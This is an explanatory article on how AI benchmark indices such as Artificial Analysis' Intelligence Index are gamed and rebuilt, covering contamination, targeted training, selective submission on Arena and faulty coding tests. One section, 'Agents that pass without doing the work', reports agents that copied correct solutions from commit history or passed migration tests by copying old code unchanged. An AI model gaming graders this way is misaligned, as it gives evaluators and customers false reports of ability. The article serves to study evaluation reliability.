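# How AI Benchmark Indices Are Rebuilt Against Gaming

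## What a benchmark index is and what can go wrong with its score

A benchmark index is a single score for an artificial intelligence (AI) model that combines the model's results on several tests. Buyers, investors and governments use index scores to compare models they have no time to test themselves. A high score can bring in customers and money, so the companies that build models have reasons to raise it, including in ways that don't make the model better at anything else. The organisations that run the indices respond by rebuilding them. They replace old tests with harder ones, keep questions or answers secret, and issue new versions. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company in San Francisco, rebuilt its Intelligence Index several times in 2026.

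### From one test to an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The simplest kind is like a school exam, with questions, an answer key, and a grader, the person or program that checks answers against the key. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, experts with PhDs get 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with web access.

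Many newer benchmarks have no answer key in this sense. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 jobs that a model must carry out on a computer's command line, and automated checks pass or fail the finished work. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 questions about long professional documents, another language model grades each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer that misses any criterion earns nothing. The scoring rule is as much a part of the benchmark as the tasks are, because the same answers would produce a different score if partial credit were given.

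The maintainer of a benchmark or index is the organisation that chooses, runs and revises it, and the developer is the organisation that builds the model being tested. Maintainers usually publish results as a leaderboard, a list of models in order of score. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) distinguishes leaderboards that use fixed tests from "arena" leaderboards, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

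An index goes one step further and turns several benchmark results into one number, usually a weighted average:

I = Σ w·s

Here s is the model's score on one benchmark, w is the weight that the maintainer gives that benchmark, and Σ means that the products are added up over all the benchmarks. The weights sum to 1. Take three invented tests and two invented models:

| Test | Weight | Model A | Model B |
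|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| Science | 0.3 | 40 | 60 |
| Factual recall | 0.2 | 80 | 75 |
| **Index** | | **58** | **58** |

Model A's index is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 58. Model B's is also 58, although a chemist and a programmer would want different models. Swapping the coding and science weights would break the tie, with Model A falling to 54 and Model B rising to 60, even though neither model had changed. The weights also give a developer who wants to raise the index quickly a reason to focus on coding, because ten extra points on the coding test add five to the index, while ten on factual recall add only two.

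Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, as Artificial Analysis describes it, averages nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). Each benchmark counts for between 5% and 15% of the score. Some results are not percentages and have to be converted. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, graders compare models' work partly in pairs, which produces a rating like those used in chess. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a model rated 1,500 gets 0.5. Choices like this are reasonable, but another maintainer could make them differently. A version of an index is therefore a stated set of benchmarks, weights and grading rules, and even a small change makes a new version. Version 5.0.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI 趋势* ("AI trends"), uses Terminal-Bench 4.1 in place of 4.0.

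### How much of a score is luck

Even an honest score on a sound test is partly luck. The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all those the maintainer could have asked, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual way to estimate how different. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and each answer counts as 1 or 0. The variance of one answer is then p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

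SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so analysts use the share of questions that the model got right. For a model with 60 right answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives a range of about 50% to 70%. That range is wide, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

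The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone. If both scores have a standard error of 4.9 points, the standard error of the gap is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or 6.9 points, and the gap has to reach almost 14 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question instead. They have usually answered the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so part of the luck cancels out. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, a gap of about 10 points is enough.

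Averaging several tests also reduces random error. If each of the three invented tests above had 100 questions and their errors were independent, Model A's index of 58 would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is smaller than that of any single test. A lead of one or two points on such an index would still be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The formula tends to understate the error on small tests. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time on tests of 100 questions. When a model gets every question right, the formula gives an error of zero, even though the true score is still uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The current Intelligence Index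 includes several tests that small, the smallest with 40 questions. The formula can also understate the error when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping. Running each task several times, as Artificial Analysis does on some benchmarks, reduces the error from chance variation between a model's attempts but not the error from the choice of tasks.

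### Why developers aim at the score

Artificial Analysis says that thousands of enterprises refer to its website every day when choosing AI technology, and it lists J.P. Morgan, the US Federal Reserve System and the *Financial Times* among those that have publicly cited it. These are the company's own claims to potential customers, but there is outside evidence that the scores matter. Investors see them in the financial press. When the Chinese developer MiniMax was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings* mentioned that the company's M2 model had ranked in the global top five on Artificial Analysis. South Korea's government based 25 of the 100 points in one round of a contest for national AI projects on the Intelligence Index. Lee (2026) covered the case in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*,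 when a losing company objected.

That company, Motif, had already used the index for publicity. In July 2026 it announced that a preview of its model had scored 44, level with a model from the much better-known Chinese developer DeepSeek (서, 2026, *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*). It also claimed a place in the top three ranks among open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download).

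Not everyone who chooses a model looks at leaderboards. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer scientists recruited through one Canadian university. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of their own colleagues, and five had barely heard of leaderboards. This group is a poor guide to corporate buyers, though, and a developer may benefit from a high score even if only one ministry or large customer looks at it.

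Once a score is worth having for its own sake, Goodhart's law applies: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart first made the observation about monetary policy in the 1970s, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audits of British universities. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI, explaining that a benchmark score is informative only while it correlates with the ability it is supposed to measure, and that optimising for the score weakens this correlation. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that designers of human exams have long had to deal with such problems too, including coaching and questions becoming known.

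Gaming means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect some gaming, but it cannot be used to tell whether a score is one point too high or twenty.

### Four problems that look alike

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart because they all score near its ceiling. Similarly, if the ten best pupils in a class all score between 97 and 99 on an exam, the marks may be fair, but they are useless for picking the best pupil. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions. The gaps between the top models must be small enough to be explained by sampling error, and the scores must be close to the highest level the test seems to allow. That level can be below 100%, since a perfect model will score only about 97% if 3% of the answers in the key are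 wrong. When the best models bunch together far below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation instead, because a better model could still score clearly higher. Saturation can happen without any gaming, and on a sound test it is good news because it means that models have mastered the task.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. The resulting score reflects memory as well as ability, and outsiders cannot easily work out how much each contributes.

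Targeted training, often called "benchmaxxing" in the industry, means training a model on material made to resemble a particular benchmark, without using its actual questions. It is harder to judge than contamination because practice can teach something real. A pupil who works through five hundred mock algebra problems has probably learned some algebra. The training is gaming only to the extent that the gain fails to carry over to other tasks of the same kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a subtler form, in which a developer runs a benchmark repeatedly during development and keeps whichever settings score best. This fits the model to the test even if nobody writes mock questions.

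Selective submission means testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The published score is real, but it tends to overstate how well that version would do on another similar test. If ten versions have the same true ability and luck affects each score independently, the best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. On a 100-question test with a true score of 60%, that is between seven and eight percentage points, even though no version is better than the others.

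Maintainers have three main tools against these problems. They can set harder tasks. They can keep the questions unpublished (a private test set) or keep the answers secret even if the questions are public (held-out answers). They can also make rules about submissions, such as how many versions a developer may enter.

| Problem | Harder tasks | Private questions or answers | Submission rules |
|---|---|---|---|
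| Saturation | Help until models catch up | No direct help | No help |
| Contamination | Help only until the new questions spread | Help while the secret holds | Little help |
| Targeted training | Help if practising for the tasks builds useful ability | Partial help, since developers can still imitate the style | Little help |
| Selective submission | No help | Help only if the maintainer counts the attempts | Help if they limit attempts or require every result to appear |

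Keeping the questions secret does not alone prevent the problem in the bottom row, because a developer can pick the luckiest of ten versions without seeing a question. Artificial Analysis itself offers developers private benchmarking and help with launches, which is an ordinary commercial service. Whether it leaves room for selective submission depends on which results the developer has to make public.

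### Harder, private or public

There are three positions on how to rebuild an index. One is to keep making the tests harder and closer to real work, and to retire each one as it saturates. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from the index in September, citing saturation. The second is to keep test material secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) has also moved far in this direction, reporting at the launch of version 5 in October that 60% of the index used private test sets or held-out answers. The third is to make the tests public, so that outsiders can find mistakes in the answer key, rerun the grader and argue about whether the tasks measure anything worth measuring, instead of having to trust the maintainer.

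A maintainer can combine these positions, for example by publishing a private test after retiring it. The right balance depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer. The first is whether a test stays secret when the maintainer has to put its questions to models that run on other companies' computers. The second is whether private tests give different results from public ones. If they do not, secrecy stops outsiders from checking the test and gains little in return. The third is whether outsiders can detect training for a test, given that real progress also raises scores. The fourth is whether readers can compare scores from different versions of an index. This requires linking, which means placing results from different tests or versions on one common scale. Without it, a model that scored 50 on last spring's version may be better than, worse than or as good as a model that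 scores 45 on this autumn's.

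## How developers raise a score without raising ability

To find out how many points gaming has added to a score, a researcher needs a second measurement that the gaming could not have affected, such as a fresh test of equal difficulty. Good ones are scarce because they take time and money to make. Each covers one benchmark over a limited period, so a loss of eight points on one fresh test does not reliably predict the loss on another.

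### An arithmetic test and its twin

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured contamination by comparing many models' accuracy on two sets of problems. OpenAI released the first, GSM8k, in 2021. It has 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and developers quoted scores on it for years while the problems circulated on the web. The second, GSM1k, is a private set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, which the data company Scale AI had people write without help from language models.

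The comparison works only if the new test is as hard as GSM8k, and most of the team's effort went into matching the difficulty. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took the same number. Other people solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. This check and a final review cut 2,108 drafts to 1,375. The team then dropped another 170 so that the answers in both sets would be similar in size.

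Zhang and colleagues also tested how closely the new problems matched those in GSM8k. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models with training data from before GSM8k existed scored about the same on both sets. The new set may be slightly easier, so a model that had learned arithmetic without memorizing the old problems should do at least as well on it.

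Some models did worse, by up to 8 percentage points according to the later conference version of the paper. An early version gave a maximum of 13. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. The 8-point drop is the largest of many results, so it probably includes some bad luck, but luck would not lower accuracy for nearly every model in a family.

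The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8k, which should be high if the model had memorised it. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This is decent evidence of memorisation, but it leaves most of the variation in the gaps unexplained. Training on problems that imitate GSM8k could explain some of it, and a developer who kept choosing the training run that scored best on GSM8k would get a similar gap.

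The affected models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Mistral Large, the biggest Mistral model, was the only one in its family with no sign of a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, so that having seen the test no longer matters much. If so, contamination should matter most on tests that are still hard for the best models. GSM8k was no longer one of these by mid-2024, when top scores were above 95%.

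### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was much harder. Its 500 programming tasks each come from a real problem reported in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before a human programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Automated tests that the model cannot see then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and removed those with obvious faults. Developers soon quoted scores on it at almost every major launch.

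In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests.

The contamination was hard to avoid, because developers train models on public code, which includes the human fixes. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task and the human fix, and up to 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. In cases of strong contamination, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification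 code, and its output included the line numbers of the change.

This proves exposure, but not how many points it was worth. The faulty tests allow a rough estimate. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required some detail of the original fix, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description had left out.

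A model that has never seen the original fix can pass a test like that only by a lucky guess. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced the unmentioned feature. Since 31 tasks are 6.2% of 500, memory may have added about six points to the model's score on these tasks alone. The figure would be lower if some of the 31 were lucky guesses, and it leaves out any help from memory on ordinary tasks.

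The audit also implies a ceiling of about 84% for a model that doesn't remember the fixes, because 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks are faulty, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%. As scores approach the ceiling, the unsolved tasks are increasingly those with unstated requirements, which a model can meet most easily by remembering them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

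OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. The same probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. "We retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro," OpenAI wrote, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

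The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that top scores on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as flawed. Five experienced developers who reviewed the same cases counted 249. The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, so what counts as broken is partly a matter of judgement. Some tasks were clearly broken, such as one whose description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

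Both benchmarks took their tasks from the histories of real software projects. The projects' programmers wrote the tests to confirm one known change and did not design them to accept every correct solution. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail consisting of published audits, a list of the hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful here because a model that did much better on the faulty tasks than its results on the sound ones would predict has probably seen the answers.

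### Llama 4 and the choice of which model to submit

Chatbot Arena, whose operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes and so has no answer key to leak. Visitors ask their own questions and do not know which two models are answering. Arena turns the votes into chess-style scores, where the expected share of votes for model A against model B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

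with A and B standing for the two scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

Meta used this leaderboard when it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The announcement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, credited an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with a score of 1417, enough for second place. The downloadable Maverick was a different model, and it came 32nd when Arena tested it a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Models in neighbouring places often have very similar scores, so the thirty-place gap may be smaller than it sounds, but it is still far too large to ignore.

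Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were longer than usual, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When Arena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, the model dropped from second to fifth. Arena also said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the model's uneven quality outside Arena to early problems at the services running it.

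In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. The Decoder reported the interview in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him. His account agrees with what Arena had already found.

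Three weeks after the launch, researchers from Cohere, a developer of language models, and several universities and institutes published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a long critique of Arena. Using data covering about two million votes and 243 models, they found that Arena let developers test many anonymous versions of a model at once and then publish the score of only one. In March 2025 alone, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard. Google had 10 over the first three months of the year, the start-up Reka had one, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images.

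### How much the best of 27 overstates

The bias from selective submission depends on the number of variants and on how precisely Arena measures them. If N variants are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the true one on average by

bias = c(N) × σ

Here c(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It grows slowly with N:

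| Variants tested | c(N) | Bias if σ = 10 points | Bias if σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and random error gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, publishing only the highest score overstates the model's ability by about 20 points on average. Testing 50 variants instead of 27 adds only a couple of points to this bias, whereas collecting four times as many votes per variant would halve it.

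Variants usually differ in true quality, and then part of the gain is real. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of τ, the winner's measured lead over the average variant will be c(N) × √(σ² + τ²), and a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead reflects true quality. With 27 variants and both standard deviations at 10 points, the lead is about 28 points. The developer gets a model that is about 14 points better than the average variant, with a score inflated by about another 14.

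Much of the dispute came from confusing measurement error with real differences between variants. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that they had drawn numbers from a bell curve of arbitrary width, and that the result counted real differences between variants as bias. The first objection was a good one, and the revised paper simulates individual votes and uses the same kind of ranking model as Arena. It puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points, although a summary box still gives 100 points for ten. A 50-point gain would require the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Measurement error alone is unlikely to produce that much variation, so much of the gain would have to be real improvement.

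LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the bias at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives about the same result if each variant's score has an error of 5 points. With the same error, Meta's 27 variants would give a bias of about 10 points.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method on the real leaderboard. They entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by entering a model more than once. If the margins are 95% intervals, each of the identical entries had a standard error of 10 or 11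 points, and a 17-point gap between them is unremarkable. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of that gap was probably real.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that this misses the problem, because the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. He wanted a footnote beside each top score giving the number of variants the developer had tried and how they had performed.

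LMArena's later, better answer was that voting continues after a model's release and the new votes have no selection bias. If it pools all the votes, a bias of 20 points from 2,000 votes before release falls to 10 points after 2,000 new votes and to 4 points after 8,000. The bias does shrink this way, but the score is still least reliable at launch, when journalists and customers are most interested. LMArena also defended the testing itself. The Decoder quotes its operators as writing that if testing helps developers suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is reasonable as long as the public gets the version that scored well, but with Llama 4 it did not.

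The critics had a stake because Cohere competes with the companies they accused Arena of favouring, and some of the critics had entered Cohere models. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. LMArena answered that any developer could test variants, subject to capacity, and that it had helped Cohere to test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This dispute doesn't change the arithmetic of picking the best of N variants.

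Arena has since changed its rules. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. Its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treat the score of every model that Arena tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. A developer who wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The newest rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep these provisions.

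Arena's current rules would probably have prevented the Llama 4 episode, and they account for most of the luck in the scores, at least for readers who notice the word "preliminary". Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Arena has not added the footnote Willison proposed, so readers cannot tell whether a new model was the developer's first attempt or its thirtieth.

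### Training on a leaderboard's own data

Private testing also lets developers see what Arena's visitors ask. A developer whose model runs on its own servers can record every question Arena sends it, and entering more variants brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%.

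To test how much training on arena conversations raises a score, researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the share of arena conversations in their training data, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. Each copy then answered ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from arena users, and another language model judged each answer against that of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The copy with no arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%.

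A win rate on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so luck cannot explain a rise of 26 points. Singh and colleagues also tested the three copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The copy without arena data scored 66.5%, and the others scored 64.4% and 65.9%. The researchers concluded that the gains did not carry over to tasks outside the arena.

The experiment shows that the model adapted to the kind of question in the test, which is some way short of cheating. The experiment treated ArenaHard as held out from training, but its questions came from the same population of users as the training data. A model that has learned to answer those users better has learned something they value. MMLU is also a poor test of that benefit, since there is no obvious reason why practice in conversation would improve general knowledge. A better check would have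 used a different set of real users with different habits. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the 26-point gain came from better answers and how much came from a style the judge happened to favor.

Training on one month's Arena questions gives a developer practice, but it also reveals a small part of the next month's test, because visitors repeat questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies.

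LMArena objected to extrapolating from ArenaHard to the arena because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automated judge instead of human voters. The two rankings correlate at 98.6%, but that figure comes from models not tuned in this experiment, and a correlation can break down once developers optimize for one of the measures. The 26-point rise is good evidence that arena data helps on arena-like tests, but nobody has measured how much that data would raise a score on the live leaderboard.

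Arena still shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests, and discloses this in its rules. For fixed benchmarks, developers can get something similar from firms that sell training data in the style of particular tests.

### Agents that pass without doing the work

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. It can use these tools to search the files around the task or look up the answer. If the grader checks only the final result, an agent that finds the answer this way gets the same score as one that works it out. This can happen without the developer planning it or knowing about it.

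In mid-June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its Coding Agent Index, which is separate from its Intelligence Index. The Decoder reports that it did so because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of all changes to the code. The benchmark also had broken tasks.

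When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE, the ranking changed. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with the newer Fable 5 model came first with 77. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index.

Replacing one unsound component, SWE-bench Pro, changed a leading agent's score by 11 points, several times the gap between first and second place. The scores alone are not enough to conclude that Codex had been honest while its rivals copied, since an agent that did badly on SWE-bench Pro because of the benchmark's unstated requirements would show the same pattern.

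Agents can also exploit a grader that checks the wrong thing. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studies migrations, in which a programmer rebuilds a whole software project on newer technology while keeping its behaviour the same. The usual tests check only behaviour, and the old program already behaves correctly, so an agent can pass by copying it without changing anything of substance. The benchmark therefore checks whether each of its 20 migrations took place at all before it runs the behavioural tests and has six independent coding agents examine the result.

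Grading mistakes can be as large as any of these effects, and they can also lower a model's score. After the Llama 4 launch, Artificial Analysis noticed that its grader was rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that accepting them raised the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, from 36 to 43 on the Intelligence Index, but raised Maverick only from 49 to 50. A maintainer who sees a sudden jump in a score has to rule out errors like this before suspecting the developer. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this mistake or the copied migrations.

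## The case for replacing old tests with harder ones

The first argument for harder tests is that several popular tests were saturated by the end of 2025. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 96.68% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for American school pupils. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 0.2-point gap is too small to show which model is better.

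Suppose model B makes half as many mistakes as model A. On an easy test of 100 questions, A might score 97% and B 98.5%. The 1.5-point gap is smaller than its standard error of 2.1 points. On a harder test of the same length, A might score 60% and B 80%. The gap is now 20 points with a standard error of 6.3, so it is unlikely to be luck. But a test can also be too hard. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, GPT-5.2 led in January 2026 with 11.6%, and several models solved nothing, so the test could not rank those models against each other.

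Maintainers therefore aim for tests that are hard but not impossible. *Terminal-Bench*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that existing benchmarks are either unlike real work or too easy for the best models, and offers 89 command-line tasks as a remedy. For its science benchmark, the Terminal-Bench team wanted the best models to solve only 10–20% of the tasks at release, telling possible contributors that "easy tasks don't drive progress."

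Harder tests may also be harder to game. A developer can prepare a model for a multiple-choice question by training it on a few hundred similar ones. A task that takes hundreds of steps has no short answer to memorise, and a model that has practised all the steps has learned something a customer might pay for. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis said its changes brought the index closer to real problems and reduced saturation, but it credited private test sets with preventing gaming, so the argument that long tasks resist narrow preparation needs separate evidence.

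### Ten versions in eleven months

Counting small corrections, Artificial Analysis issued ten versions of its Intelligence Index between January and early December 2026. Six of them matter most here:

| Version | Added or upgraded | Removed without a direct successor | Stated reason | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Saturation; more useful work | GPT-5.2, 50 |
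| 4.1, June | GDPval-AA v2; Terminal-Bench 2.1; τ³-Banking | IFBench | Saturation; harder agent tasks | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| 4.1.1, August | New judge models; newer τ³-Banking | None | More reliable grading | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | Saturation; realism; gaming | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0; AutomationBench-AA in place of τ³-Banking | None | Saturation; realism; gaming | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 |
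| 5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science; HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience v1.1, CritPt v2 hard subset | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | Tasks closer to current use; more private data | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

The January rebuild lowered the top score from 73 to 50 without any model getting worse. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes this as a deliberate attempt to restore room for improvement. The rebuild replaced tests of school mathematics and general knowledge with CritPt, GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and spreadsheets for 44 occupations, and AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong guesses about facts. The new tests still did not separate the leading models, whose top three scores The Decoder gave as 50, 49 and 48. The DeepLearning.AI article also criticised the new suite for failing to "break up the pack", and it disclosed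 that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, has an investment in Artificial Analysis.

In June Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of how well models follow precise instructions, because it no longer distinguished the best models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60 but was unavailable to customers at the time, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the best available model, with 56. By August the top score was 63.

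Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but that progress in the preceding weeks had made an interim version urgent. It released that version, 4.2, on 4 September. Version 4.3 replaced it less than a month later and brought forward more of the changes planned for version 5, which came out on 27 October. All three tests removed from the index that day had public questions.

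None of the ten tests in January's index remained in its original form by the end of October. Smaller updates to the index changed the grading. Two in September replaced judge models and adjusted how ratings are calculated, and one in November regraded CritPt. The latest, version 5.0.2, kept Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks but updated the programs that check them, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

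Replacing the tests restored some headroom. On the version 5 tests that report a percentage, the best scores at launch ranged from 33% on GDP.pdf to 78% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine office workflows.

### An office project, a code review and a laboratory

AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science each carry 15% of the index.

AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects with 91 tasks in total, which specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing. A model has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations from a messy collection of files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 workplace chat messages, some of which contradict each other. The model works on a computer without internet access and can take up to 500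 turns on each task.

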